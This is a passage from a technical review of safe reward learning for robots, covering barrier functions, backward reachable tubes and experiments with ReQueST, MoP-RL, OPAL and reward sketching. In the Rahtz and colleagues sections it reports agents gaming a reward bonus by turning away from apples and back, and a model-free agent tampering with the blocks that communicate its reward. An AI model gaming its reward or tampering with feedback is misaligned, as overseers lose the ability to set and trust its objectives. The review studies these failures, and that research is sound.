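Covering a region of diameter $r$ takes on the order of $(r/\varepsilon)^d$ samples, where $d$ is the number of quantities that describe the state. The number of samples therefore grows exponentially with $d$, and halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by $2^d$. The table uses $r/\varepsilon = 100$ and leaves out constants. It includes a simulated car from *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021).

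| System | $d$ | Samples | Recording time at 10 samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test (Robey and colleagues) | 2 | $10^4$ | 17 minutes |
| Car keeping to its lane (Lindemann and colleagues) | 4 | $10^8$ | 116 days |
| Two aircraft avoiding each other (Robey and colleagues) | 6 | $10^{12}$ | 3,200 years |
| Latent code of the racing game | 32 | $10^{64}$ | $3 \times 10^{55}$ years |

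Neither group needed nearly this many samples, because the samples have to cover only the region the group wants to certify. Robey and colleagues note that experts keep to a small part of the state space, which greatly reduces the region's diameter. A delivery robot's speed, heading and position also vary together, so its states fill far less space than they would if each quantity varied independently over its full range. But the certificate is then valid only in that small region, and the exponent remains a serious obstacle for anything that works from raw images.

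Lindemann and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating a few quantities from each camera image, such as the car's distance from the middle of its lane. Their method also tolerates errors in the dynamics model if the size of those errors is known. An error in the estimated state has the same effect as a wider gap between samples, so a worse camera requires denser demonstrations or a larger margin. They must assume that each image corresponds to only one state, up to a known error. That assumption would fail for the film of ice, which barely changes a picture of the canal path.

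The ε-net condition ensures that $h$ is positive between the samples, but not that the states there are safe. If the path has a hole narrower than the gap between two recorded tracks, $h$ may be positive in the middle of the hole. Robey and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the states around the samples lie within a safe set specified in advance, such as all positions in which two aircraft are at least a minimum distance apart. Nobody can check this assumption when the unsafe states are unknown.

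Lindemann and colleagues also choose their negative examples without knowing which states are dangerous. They label a sample unsafe if it lies at the edge of the data, meaning that few other samples have it among their nearest neighbours. In the driving test, they set the threshold so that 40% of the expert's states received this label. This treats the edge of the demonstrations as the edge of safety, much like the rule that forbids everything unvisited, but the barrier function also provides an assurance that the robot can stay inside the region.

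That assurance depends partly on what the demonstrators do near the edge. Robey and colleagues recommend demonstrations that show how to move away from the unsafe set. A driver who keeps to the middle of the canal path provides no such examples. It would be more useful to place the robot half a metre from the water, with a rope attached, and record the driver steering it back at low speed.

### Failure and the point of no return

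Even perfect inference from demonstrations may not recover the failure states themselves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *failure set*, such as all states in which the robot is in the canal, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also includes every state from which nothing the robot does can guarantee that it avoids failure. If the robot is heading straight for the water at speed $v$ and can only brake, with a deceleration of $a$, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. At 2 metres per second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, this is 2 metres. A robot moving at that speed 1.5 metres from the edge is therefore already in the tube, although it has not yet reached the water.

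An expert who never fails must also stay out of the tube, since entering it would lead to failure. Staying out of the tube is also enough to avoid failure, because the tube contains the failure set. The rules "avoid failure" and "avoid the tube" therefore permit the same behaviour, and no number of safe demonstrations can show which one the expert was following. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of inverse constraint learning, which compares the expert's states with those of an unconstrained policy, recovers exactly the tube. The proof assumes unlimited data and an expert who is optimal apart from some deliberate randomness. With limited demonstrations, the inferred set will usually also contain harmless states that the expert happened not to visit.

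For the robot that made the recordings, the tube is more useful than the failure set, because it lets even a short-horizon planner detect when the next state is one from which the robot cannot stop in time.

The tube depends on the dynamics, however, so it may be wrong for another robot or in other weather. If rain halves the deceleration, the robot needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. At that speed and 3 metres from the edge, it will end up in the canal, even though the constraint learned in dry weather permits that state. A check of only the current state would miss this, but a planner with an accurate model of wet ground and a long enough horizon would predict that the robot later enters the forbidden set. For a robot with better brakes, the old constraint is too strict. A robot that can decelerate at 4 metres per second squared stops from 2 metres per second within half a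 metre, but the constraint would still forbid it to travel at that speed anywhere within 2 metres of the water.

Slow demonstrations reduce this dependence. A robot that is barely moving can stop almost anywhere, so at that speed the tube is nearly identical to the canal. Recordings of slow driving close to the edge would therefore show where the water is, and engineers could recompute the tube for each new set of brakes.

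Labels can avoid this dependence on the dynamics if they mark the unsafe state itself. A label that marks a picture of the robot in the water as unsafe is correct for every robot and in all weather. But a simulator trained only on safe driving may not produce such pictures, so the person may have to judge the approach to the water instead. Whether an approach at 2 metres per second is already too fast depends on the brakes, so those labels depend on the dynamics just as a constraint inferred from demonstrations does.

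## Experiments with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three simulated domains. A program gave all the labels, so human error played no part. The outcome depended on whether the queries included unsafe states and whether the reward model learned from those queries.

### The three domains

The simplest domain is digit classification, which has no dynamics. The state is a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, and the only action is to name the digit. The agent sees only the digits 5 to 9 in the training environment and only 0 to 4 in the test environment. ReQueST generates images, and the simulated user names them. Reddy and colleagues used only the disagreement and novelty scores, because the scores for highest and lowest predicted reward have no use in a task with a single step and no unsafe states.

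In the navigation task, the goal is in the lower left of the square, near the training start at (0, 0), and the trap is in the upper right, near the test start at (1, 1). The program labels a transition good if it ends in the goal, unsafe if it ends in the trap, and neutral otherwise.

Car Racing shows the track from above. Driving onto a new stretch of road is good, returning to an old stretch is neutral, and leaving the road is unsafe. The initial states for training and testing come from the same distribution, because the task was hard enough without a shift.

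Both baselines act in the training environment and have the program label what happened. One plans with the current reward model, an approach adapted from Christiano and colleagues, and the other acts at random.

### Results

In navigation, ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' reward models classified none of the unsafe states correctly, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

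Avoiding the trap did not guarantee success. In Leike and Reddy's charts, ReQueST's agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of tests and presumably ran out of time in the rest. The baselines never reached the goal.

The baselines failed because the first labelled data were misleading. The demonstrations run up and to the right from the starting corner, through neutral states and into the goal. A reward model trained on them predicts that going further up and to the right is better still, but that direction leads to the trap. The baselines did not correct this error because their agents seldom travelled far past the goal. ReQueST's first highest-reward queries lay in the upper right corner, and the program labelled them neutral. A few rounds later, the highest-reward queries fell inside the goal and the lowest-reward ones inside the trap. The disagreement queries lay along the borders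 of both regions, and the novelty queries lay in the corners of the square.

The baselines also rarely entered the trap during training. The experiment therefore compares an agent that learned about a distant danger before deployment with agents that did not, rather than a harmful way of learning with a harmless one.

ReQueST also did substantially better than the baselines on the digits. In Car Racing, its reward came close to 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. Reddy and colleagues attribute the racing result mostly to the variety of ReQueST's queries, since the baselines' queries were similar to one another and rarely showed the car off the road.

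ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse, when the digit and navigation models were evaluated in the training environment. Real trajectories are more useful than imagined ones if they come from the states where the agent will later act. In Car Racing, however, ReQueST clearly outperformed the baselines even though the training and test environments were the same.

A further comparison helps separate the benefit of having a generative model from the benefit of searching it. The baseline here drew its imagined queries at random: images from random latent codes, positions from anywhere in the square, and imagined drives with random actions. ReQueST did significantly better than this baseline in Car Racing, but in the other two domains it mainly learned faster. Random queries are a strong baseline in navigation. If the trap covers 5% of the square, 60 of them will land in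 it three times on average. Much of the navigation result therefore comes from being able to place a query anywhere, and less from choosing where to place it.

### Realism and the four kinds of query

Reddy and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, the penalty for implausible queries. An intermediate value worked best for the digits. In navigation, they compared only $\lambda = 0$ with shooting, and $\lambda = 0$ was essential, as intended. In Car Racing, shooting worked best. They conclude that unrealistic queries help when the test differs greatly from training.

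They then removed the acquisition functions one at a time. For the digits, removing disagreement hurt performance. Removing novelty hurt at first but helped once the reward model had enough labels. The novelty queries had latent codes far from those of the labelled images, but the decoded pictures were grainy and kept showing the same few digits. Distance between codes was a poor guide to what a person would find new, as with the film of ice on the canal path. In navigation, only removing disagreement hurt performance.

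In Car Racing, removing the lowest-reward queries hurt performance the most, because the reward model was then trained on few unsafe transitions and was worse at detecting them. Car Racing is the closest of the three domains to a robot with a camera, so this result is a good reason to search deliberately for bad behaviour.

### What the models had already seen

According to the appendix and a footnote, Reddy and colleagues trained the digit autoencoder on all ten digits, although the training environment contained only five. The digits 0 to 4 were therefore new to the reward model but not to the model that generated the queries, which changes how the results should be read. ReQueST needed labels for these digits, but it did not have to generate them without training images. An autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9 might produce something like a 3 by opening the left side of an 8, but the experiment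 did not test this.

The navigation task did not depend on recordings, because it used a hand-written dynamics model and each query was a position in the square. In that model, the trap is a region labeled as bad that does not affect how the agent moves, whereas a canal changes both what the motors do and what the camera records.

Random recordings would have contained almost nothing from near the trap. Suppose that every step has the full length of 0.01 and a random direction. After 1,000 steps, the agent is typically about $0.01\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.32$ from where it started. The chance that it is more than a distance of 1 away is about

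$$e^{-1^2/(1000 \times 0.01^2)} = e^{-10},$$

or one in 22,000. A learned dynamics model could probably cope with this, because the same rule of motion holds everywhere in the square. A learned initial-state model could not, because every recording would begin at (0, 0).

Car Racing is the only domain where the dynamics model was learned from recordings, and its queries began in recorded states. The imagined clips show the car driving onto the grass, so the recordings evidently included such moments. Even if these moments were rare, a large set of recordings can contain enough of them to train a dynamics model when a small labelled set has too few to train a reward model. ReQueST was useful because it found these moments and had them labelled.

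None of the experiments in the three domains tested whether a learned initial-state model can produce a danger that is missing from its data. Only the digit experiment used a learned model to generate starting states, and that model's data included the test digits. The experiments show that if the models can already represent a danger, ReQueST can find it and have it labelled without sending the agent into it. Researchers could easily set up a stricter test by training the digit autoencoder on 5 to 9 alone, or by deleting every off-road frame from the racing recordings before training.

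### Comparing imagined trajectories

ReQueST requires a label on every transition. Liu and colleagues reduce this work with MoP-RL (model-based preference-based reinforcement learning), in which the user picks the better of two imagined trajectories. In their experiments, a program simulated the user; it made no mistakes but skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards. They compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a leading method that learns from comparisons without a dynamics model. In the table, "exploratory runs" are real runs recorded before any comparisons, and "training runs" are real runs made while the reward model was learning.

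| Task and number of comparisons | Method | Exploratory runs | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with coordinates, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze with images, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| | MoP-RL with 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 69% success |
| Robot arm scratching an itch, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | Reward of −46.1 |
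| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | Reward of −26.9 |

Each success rate comes from 16 test runs and each reward from four, so small differences would mean little, but most of the differences here are large. In a fourth task, MoP-RL taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip.

MoP-RL needs far fewer training runs than PEBBLE, but its dynamics model needs many exploratory runs. In the maze with coordinates, MoP-RL used 1,030 real runs in total and PEBBLE used 350. If both methods can reuse their exploratory runs, $K$ tasks take $1000 + 30K$ runs with MoP-RL and $150 + 200K$ with PEBBLE. The totals are equal at five tasks, and MoP-RL uses fewer runs beyond that. In the maze with images, MoP-RL used fewer runs in total from the first task.

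The savings do not make MoP-RL safe, because its agent acts in the real environment while the reward model is still incomplete. No task contains a state that the agent must never enter, and Liu and colleagues leave safety-critical uses to future work. The itch task comes closest to having such a state, because the program prefers trajectories in which the arm does not press too hard on the person's skin. But the exploratory runs for that task rewarded only novelty, so nothing discouraged the arm from pressing hard during them.

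MoP-RL benefits from demonstrations, and its way of using them could also work with safe recordings. Liu and colleagues train a policy to imitate the demonstrator, run it inside the dynamics model with varying amounts of random noise, and rank the less noisy runs above the noisier ones without human labels. In the maze with coordinates, two demonstrations reduced the training runs needed for full success from 30 to 18. This ranking lowers the predicted reward for behavior that appears in the noisy runs but not in the demonstrations. It would probably give a low reward to the canal, but also to the harmless space behind the depot's bins.

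*UBP2* (2026) continues this line of work with a planner that favours actions whose outcomes it is uncertain about. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it needed less experience on average than methods without this preference. However, if some unfamiliar states are dangerous, this preference would lead the agent towards them.

### Asking only about recorded behaviour

*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) avoids imagined behaviour. Its method, OPAL, selects pairs of clips from existing recordings and asks which clip in each pair is better. The clips are accurate because they show behaviour that really happened. OPAL then fits a reward model to the answers and trains a policy by *offline reinforcement learning*, which uses a fixed set of recordings and no further interaction.

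Checks made before testing OPAL showed that many common benchmarks for offline learning do not require a good reward model. On recordings of a moderately skilled one-legged robot, an agent trained with the true rewards scored 1,152, and one trained with a constant reward scored 1,193. On recordings from a maze with many different destinations, the scores were 135 with the true rewards and 31 with a constant reward.

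The cause lies in how the training works. The algorithm in these tests imitates each recorded action with a weight of

$$e^{(R - V)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the total reward that followed the action, $V$ is the total expected from that state, and $\beta$ is a constant. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and the agent simply copies the recordings. An agent trained on safe demonstrations may therefore behave safely without having learned anything about danger. A test in conditions like those of the recordings would not expose this. The agent would first have to meet a state where copying is not enough.

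In four of five tasks where the reward mattered, choosing clips by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and training on the true reward gets 100. With 15 comparisons in the larger of two mazes, the agent scored 86 using disagreement and 72 using random choice. In a traffic-merging task, random choice scored higher, 110 to 89.

One experiment comes close to the problem of unknown unsafe states. Shin and colleagues declared a region in the middle of a maze off limits, and after 25 comparisons the agent took a longer route around it. The recordings came from a robot travelling between random places in the maze before the region was forbidden, so they could include clips of the robot crossing it. If the region had been a canal, a careful operator would have recorded no such clips, and OPAL could not have included any in its comparisons.

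OPAL can still produce behaviour that no recording shows in full. An extended account, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), gives figures for a cart with a swinging pole. The agent was trained on 1,000 random runs of 200 steps, in which the pole was upright and the cart in view for an average of 23 steps. It managed 111 steps by combining short pieces of good behaviour scattered through bad runs.

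### What imagination adds to the same recordings

The results of MoP-RL and OPAL don't show what imagined queries contribute, because the two methods differ in too many other ways. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of query on the same recordings, again with labels from the true reward. The table gives the number of comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. The last column is for a method that is also allowed to act in the real environment.

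| Task | Recorded clips | Imagined clips | Clips from the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with five states | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated treatment of sepsis | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The five-state example shows where the gain comes from. Every recorded trajectory passes through a state with a negative reward, so comparing two recordings reveals little about how bad that state is. The dynamics model can join the first step of one recording to the last step of another, producing a trajectory that skips the bad state. When a person compares this trajectory with one that includes the state, the comparison immediately reveals the difference.

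Pace and colleagues' theorems describe the same effect. With recorded queries, the policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$a\,\frac{C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} + b\,\frac{C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}},$$

where $N_o$ is the number of recorded transitions and $N_p$ the number of comparisons. $C_T$ measures how poorly the recorded transitions cover the best policy, and $C_R$ how poorly the compared clips do. The factors $a$ and $b$ collect the horizon, some logarithms and other terms. With imagined queries, the limit is

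$$a\,\frac{C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{N_p}}.$$

Imagining the queries removes $C_R$ from the second term, so if $C_R$ is 10, that term reaches the same size with a hundredth of the comparisons. $C_T$ remains because the transitions still come from the recordings. Imagined queries can therefore make up for recordings that combine events in unhelpful ways, but not for recordings that lack those events.

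The algorithm trains five dynamics models and penalises imagined behaviour on which they disagree, because disagreement usually means that the recordings contain little similar behaviour. Removing the penalty made the results worse, partly because comparisons of unreliable trajectories gave the algorithm little information. In ReQueST's navigation task, by contrast, queries succeeded even though they did not account for the dynamics.

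The quality of the recordings also mattered. For the running robot, the number of comparisons fell from 50 with random data to 36 with moderately skilled data, and to 30 when the data included expert runs. But in the example with five states, perfect demonstrations worked badly because they all contained the same sequence of states and actions.

The sepsis task is the only one of the five with an obvious catastrophe, the death of a simulated patient. Its 10,000 recordings came from a nearly optimal treatment policy with 10% noise, so they probably included deaths. Hospital records would also include deaths, so medicine is one of the few settings where data about disasters already exist.

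### What perfect labels leave out

People differ from these programs in several ways. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, simulates people who choose inconsistently, give too much weight to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, and sometimes answer wrongly by accident. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) adds that people find it easier to rank clips than to score them exactly.

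Labels from people can give better or worse results than labels from a program. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as a program's to equally efficient, except on one task where they were better. They were better there because the researchers had asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright, and this guidance helped. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found human labels clearly worse in three games, including Pong, and better in only one. In those three, people had tried to help by rewarding progress towards the goal, and the resulting reward models were misaligned with the true score.

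The programs that simulate users sometimes judge clips less accurately than people do. In a maze task in *Preference Transformer* (2023), people could see which way a robot was heading and chose the right clip when the program did not. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one existing method did much worse with a program's labels than with people's. Results from simulated users are therefore not a reliable upper limit on what a method can achieve with real ones.

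The advantage of well-chosen queries may also shrink when real people answer them. In a pilot study by Shin and colleagues, six people each labelled 100 pairs of clips from the larger maze. Agents trained on 15 pairs chosen by disagreement scored 117 on average, and agents trained on 15 random pairs scored 120, compared with 135 for agents trained on the true reward. Shin and colleagues suggest that 100 pairs were too few to choose from. Even so, people's answers were good enough to train a capable agent.

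When a program supplies the labels, an experiment also can't show whether people can recognise danger in the clips ReQueST generates. Kazantzidis and colleagues later tested this with real users in Car Racing.

Labelling errors do the most harm when unsafe examples are rare. Suppose a person labels 1,000 transitions, five of them unsafe, and mislabels 1% of each kind. About ten safe transitions are then labelled unsafe, along with the five real ones, so two-thirds of the unsafe labels are false. If lowest-reward queries raise the unsafe share to half, only 1% of the unsafe labels are false. Such queries may therefore be even more useful with people than with the simulated users, which made no mistakes.

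## Experiments with human labellers in 3D environments

In Reddy and colleagues' experiments, a program supplied perfect labels, and nothing kept the agent out of danger while it recorded data. In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues instead had people record the data while trying to avoid the dangers, and had people label the imagined clips. Their agent also sees a 3D arena from the ground, which is harder to model because the dynamics model has to predict what comes into view when the agent turns.

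### The arena and its two dangers

The arena contains three apples. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent receives a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels and can turn or move forwards and backwards. It eats an apple by walking up to it. An episode ends after 900 steps (about 15 seconds) or when the agent eats the apple behind the gate.

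In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls, and falling off ends the episode. In the other version, the agent must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them communicates the reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) introduced this arrangement in *REALab* to study tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever communicates its objective. When the blocks are about a metre apart, the reward is 0. To send a reward of $r$, the environment moves one block $r$ metres further away. If the agent bumps into that block, the reward is wrong only until the next step, when the environment puts the block back, but if the agent moves the other block, every reward for the rest of the episode is wrong.

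Each version came in three sizes. The apples were in the same places in every size, but the edges or blocks were further away in the larger arenas, which left more room for error.

### How the recordings covered the arena

The 15,000 recorded trajectories contain about 10 million frames, or 46 hours of play. The instructions were mostly about variety. Contractors were to visit the gate, the middle and the edges, look at objects from many angles, sometimes walk backwards, sometimes spend most of a recording turning round, and leave some apples uneaten. The agent can move by any amount, but a keyboard key is either pressed or not, so the software randomly varied the size of each movement. Without this variation, the recordings would have contained only one speed, and the later search for informative clips would have used actions that the dynamics model had no data on.

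Rahtz and colleagues then checked the recordings by watching many at once at high speed and plotting how often each contractor stood idle or changed direction. They also used the game's true rewards to see whether enough trajectories included an eaten apple. A real environment has no such rewards, so they suggest training classifiers to recognise important situations and counting how often each occurs. These counts would only reveal gaps that somebody had thought to look for. After training, they explored the learned simulator with a keyboard, which let them try moves that the recordings might lack, such as walking off the edge backwards.

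If the first frame did not show the blocks, the dynamics model generated them in arbitrary places, because one frame contains no information about objects behind the camera. More recordings could not have solved this problem. Rahtz and colleagues therefore restricted the starting positions to those from which the blocks were likely to be visible. In both versions the agent started out facing the centre, where it would probably see the apples. These choices were sensible for an experiment, but they fitted the deployment conditions to the model, so the study did not test the kind of shift in starting states that made Reddy and colleagues' navigation task difficult.

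The simulator's images were also blurry. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The model had 50 million parameters, and training took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. Its average error on held-out recordings was about twice its error on the training recordings.

### Reward sketches

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2019) introduced reward sketching for robot arms that lift and stack objects. A person watches a video of the robot and draws a curve by moving the cursor across a drawing area. Moving the cursor plays the video forwards or backwards, and the height of the curve sets the reward at that point in the video.

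Rahtz and colleagues gave their contractors these rules, on a scale that they later divided by ten:

| What the clip shows | Height of the sketch |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
| The agent moving closer to the apple | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
| The agent too close to the edge or a block, or falling | −10 |
| A picture too blurred to understand | 0 |

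Contractors had to label danger as either present or absent, never drawing a height between 0 and −10. A nearby edge took priority over a nearby apple.

A curve contains far more information than one label for the whole clip, but people do not all use the same scale. Cabi and colleagues found that annotators agreed well on which moments in an episode were better, but were often inconsistent in how high they drew the whole curve. They therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of frames within an episode. If a person drew frame $y$ more than 0.2 higher than frame $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the training penalty was

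$$\max\{0,\; \hat{r}(x) - \hat{r}(y) + 0.1\},$$

which is zero once the predicted reward for $y$ exceeds that for $x$ by at least 0.1. Someone who draws every curve slightly too low then does little harm.

Rahtz and colleagues instead trained their network to reproduce the heights themselves, and part of their method depended on exact values. An agent rewarded for being near an apple gets the most reward by walking up to it and staying there. To make the agent eat the apple, they added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. If the predicted reward peaked at 0.65, the agent got no bonus. The agent also learned to get the bonus without eating the apple, by approaching it, turning sharply away so that it left the picture, and turning back to do the same again.

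The bonus was also very large compared with the penalties for danger. Each step beside the edge carries a penalty of 1, so a plan that spends all 100 of its steps there loses about 63 after discounting, while an apple eaten after 40 steps is worth 67. By this arithmetic, the planner should accept almost any amount of time near an edge to reach an apple. As described, the rule would also give the bonus if the predicted reward fell because the agent had moved from an apple to a block. In the cliff-edge arena, the agent faces few choices between reaching an apple and avoiding an edge, because the apples lie away from the edges.

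Newer labelling methods deal better with tasks that have several stages. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng et al., 2026) had annotators mark where each subtask of a robot's work ended and where its movements were poor or lost progress. A formula then turns these marks into a progress curve. If $k$ of $K$ subtasks are complete and the next is a fraction $p$ complete, progress is $(k+p)/K$, so an agent that has eaten one of three apples and is halfway to the second has a score of 0.5. Annotation took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 for drawing scores directly, and reviewers accepted 90% of the results without changes, compared with 76%. However, the formula treats an accident as a return to the start of the current subtask. Breaking a cup would lower the score no more than failing to pick it up, so safety would still need a separate label.

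### Two rounds of queries and a simple planner

For the first round, the dynamics model generated 500 clips from random actions, and one contractor sketched them in eight hours. Only about ten showed the agent eating an apple. The second round had 200 clips and took two hours. A search chose actions to maximize the predicted reward in half of these clips and minimize it in the other half. The search adjusted only the actions, and the dynamics model computed the rest. This is the shooting method from ReQueST's racing experiment.

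The second round serves the same purpose as the repairs that Cabi and colleagues made to their reward models. Their early robot policies often exploited "delusions", which are high predicted rewards for undesired behaviour. A person sketched rewards for some of these episodes, and the team retrained the model, usually two or three times per task. But the robot had to carry out the undesired behaviour before anyone could correct the model, whereas a search in a learned simulator can find some delusions beforehand. Kazantzidis and colleagues object that, even after such rounds, the agent can enter unsafe states if the reward model does not capture a safety requirement.

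The deployed agent chose among 128 imagined plans at a time. Each consisted of a random number of turns in one direction followed by walking straight ahead, so the dynamics model only had to be accurate for turning and walking forwards, not for every combination of movements. Even with these simple plans, 15 seconds of play took about 15 minutes of computing on 50 machines, which is too slow for a physical robot.

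### Results

In the cliff-edge arena, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training the model-free agent, which fell over 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes that contractors made while recording. The ratio therefore depends on how careful the contractors were, and Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent mistakes. Giving contractors incentives to be careful could bring the number of falls close to zero. Once deployed, the ReQueST agent made very few errors.

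ReQueST's agent did less well at the task itself. On average it ate about two of the three apples, compared with one for an agent that moved at random and all three for the model-free agent, which had the advantage of learning from the true rewards.

With the blocks, the model-free agent hardly performed the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which fixed its reward at a high value until the end of the episode and masked any reward for apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, though it touched blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the cliff-edge arena. Rahtz and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of avoiding the blocks in the smaller arenas. The large apple bonus may also have contributed.

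Part of ReQueST's advantage here comes from the source of its rewards. The model-free agent read its reward from the blocks and received no penalty for touching them. ReQueST's agent used a reward model that people had trained before deployment, so it could not raise its reward by moving the blocks. Kumar and colleagues argue that an agent in the real world can influence any feedback mechanism. Collecting labels on imagined clips before deployment removes one way of doing this, since the deployed agent can no longer affect the labellers.

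Rahtz and colleagues also trained a version of the agent on the labels good, neutral and unsafe instead of sketches. It barely managed to eat one apple consistently. The first round contained only about ten examples of an eaten apple, so the reward model had very little to learn the task from, whereas a sketch gives some reward for every step towards an apple.

Rahtz and colleagues trained dynamics models on between 1,000 and 100,000 trajectories of random actions. Prediction error fell smoothly with more data, roughly as a power law, but even with the largest dataset the predictions had some shimmering and loss of coherence. They suspect that the network's design was the main limit at that point. Using more than about 250 of the 700 sketches did not increase the number of apples eaten. Neither test measured falls, so they do not show how much data safety requires. A model could learn to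 recognise apples, which are common, from a few hundred sketches and still be unreliable in rare dangerous positions.

### A dynamics model that saw no accidents

The contractors' mistakes gave the main dynamics models some examples of unsafe states. To test whether these examples mattered, Rahtz and colleagues discarded every trajectory that contained an unsafe state, then trained new dynamics models, generated new clips, had contractors sketch them, and trained new reward models. The agent's safety at deployment did not change significantly in either version of the arena.

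This is the most direct evidence so far that safe demonstrations can be enough. The labelling rules explain much of the result. Contractors drew a reward of −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, so the reward model learned to penalise the strip of safe ground that any plan must cross before going over. Contractors had visited the edges while recording, so the dynamics model could render that strip accurately enough for people to recognise.

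Suppose that crossing the strip takes ten steps, which score −10 in total, and that the dynamics model predicts only a blur beyond it. The blur scores 0, so the plan to cross totals about −10, and the planner chooses to turn round, which scores 0. The model doesn't have to predict the fall, as long as it doesn't predict anything attractive on the far side. If it predicted an apple there that scored 0.5 per step for 50 steps, the plan would total +15 and the agent would walk off.

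The strip also protects against small errors in the dynamics model. Let $w$ be its width, and let $e$ be the largest distance between the agent's predicted and real positions after the 50 steps that it carries out before replanning. If the planned path stays out of the strip, the agent's real distance from the edge is at least

$$w - e,$$

so the agent is safe as long as $e$ is smaller than $w$. More cautious labels can therefore make up for a less accurate model, at the price of putting more safe ground off limits.

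In the cliff-edge version, a fall ended the episode, so even the full recordings contained nothing about what happened afterwards. Removing the accidents therefore discarded less information than it might seem. The result with the blocks is more informative because touching a block did not end the episode. The discarded trajectories could show blocks moving, and the agent did equally well without them.

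The reward model scores one frame at a time, so a frame taken with the agent's back to the edge may look safe. This did little harm because the planner's options did not include walking backwards. A robot that can reverse would need a rear camera or a memory of what it had passed. The amount of testing limits how small a change the experiment could detect. Each condition had 15 runs of 100 episodes, but these shared a single dynamics model. Even if an agent had no accidents in 1,500 independent episodes, its accident rate could still be as high as one in 500, at 95% confidence.

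### The porcelain cup

Rahtz and colleagues state that their method relies to some extent on near-unsafe states, and they give the counterexample mentioned earlier of a robot gripping a porcelain cup above a stone floor. In this case, $w$ in the formula above is close to zero, so there is no strip for the labeller to mark and no allowance for model error.

Careful recordings could even mislead the dynamics model. If every recorded release happens on a table, the cup stays put each time the gripper opens, and a model trained on these recordings might predict that a cup released in mid-air will hang there. A labeller who knows about gravity could still mark the open gripper as bad, but only by judging the action and ignoring what the clip shows.

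Rahtz and colleagues also suggest plastic cups as a substitute, and point out that the agent may not need to be pushed away from the danger if rewards keep it close to good behaviour. A robot rewarded for carrying the cup with its gripper closed has no reason to open it. This works if the path to the goal does not pass near the danger. In the arena with the blocks, the path often does, and an agent rewarded only for reaching apples would walk straight into the blocks.

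These results mean that the canal robot's safe demonstrations have to go close to the water, at many places and angles, and that somebody has to label those approaches as bad. Recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the path contain no accidents, so they would pass the same filter as Rahtz and colleagues' safe trajectories, but they would lack the frames that made the method work.

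### Testing the models without risking the agent

An agent trained in a learned simulator should also be testable there. Engineers could run it through thousands of simulated episodes and deploy it only if it stayed safe. Rahtz and colleagues say this requires a simulator that remains coherent for a whole episode and closely matches the real environment. Their simulator met neither condition. It was good enough to choose the next 50 steps, after which a real frame corrected it, but not to predict 900 steps.

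Rahtz and colleagues therefore tried to judge the parts separately. For the reward model, they measured the error on sketches kept out of training. They included all kinds of situation in this test set, because a random split might have left it with no clips of apples being eaten. But the error predicted the agent's performance rather poorly. The sketched clips came from random actions and from the search for extreme rewards, so they did not represent the states that the deployed agent would visit. Distances to apples were also hard to judge in blurry clips, and small differences in height could decide whether the agent received its bonus. Rahtz and colleagues started making a better test set by recording easy clips in the simulator and sketching them carefully themselves, but gave up because it took too long for all six arenas.

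In the end, the researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" environment and seeing which did best. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real-world task. Their count of training accidents includes only contractors' mistakes, not any falls during these trial runs. A team with one expensive robot would have to choose the settings without such trials, and its agent might be less safe than those in the published results.

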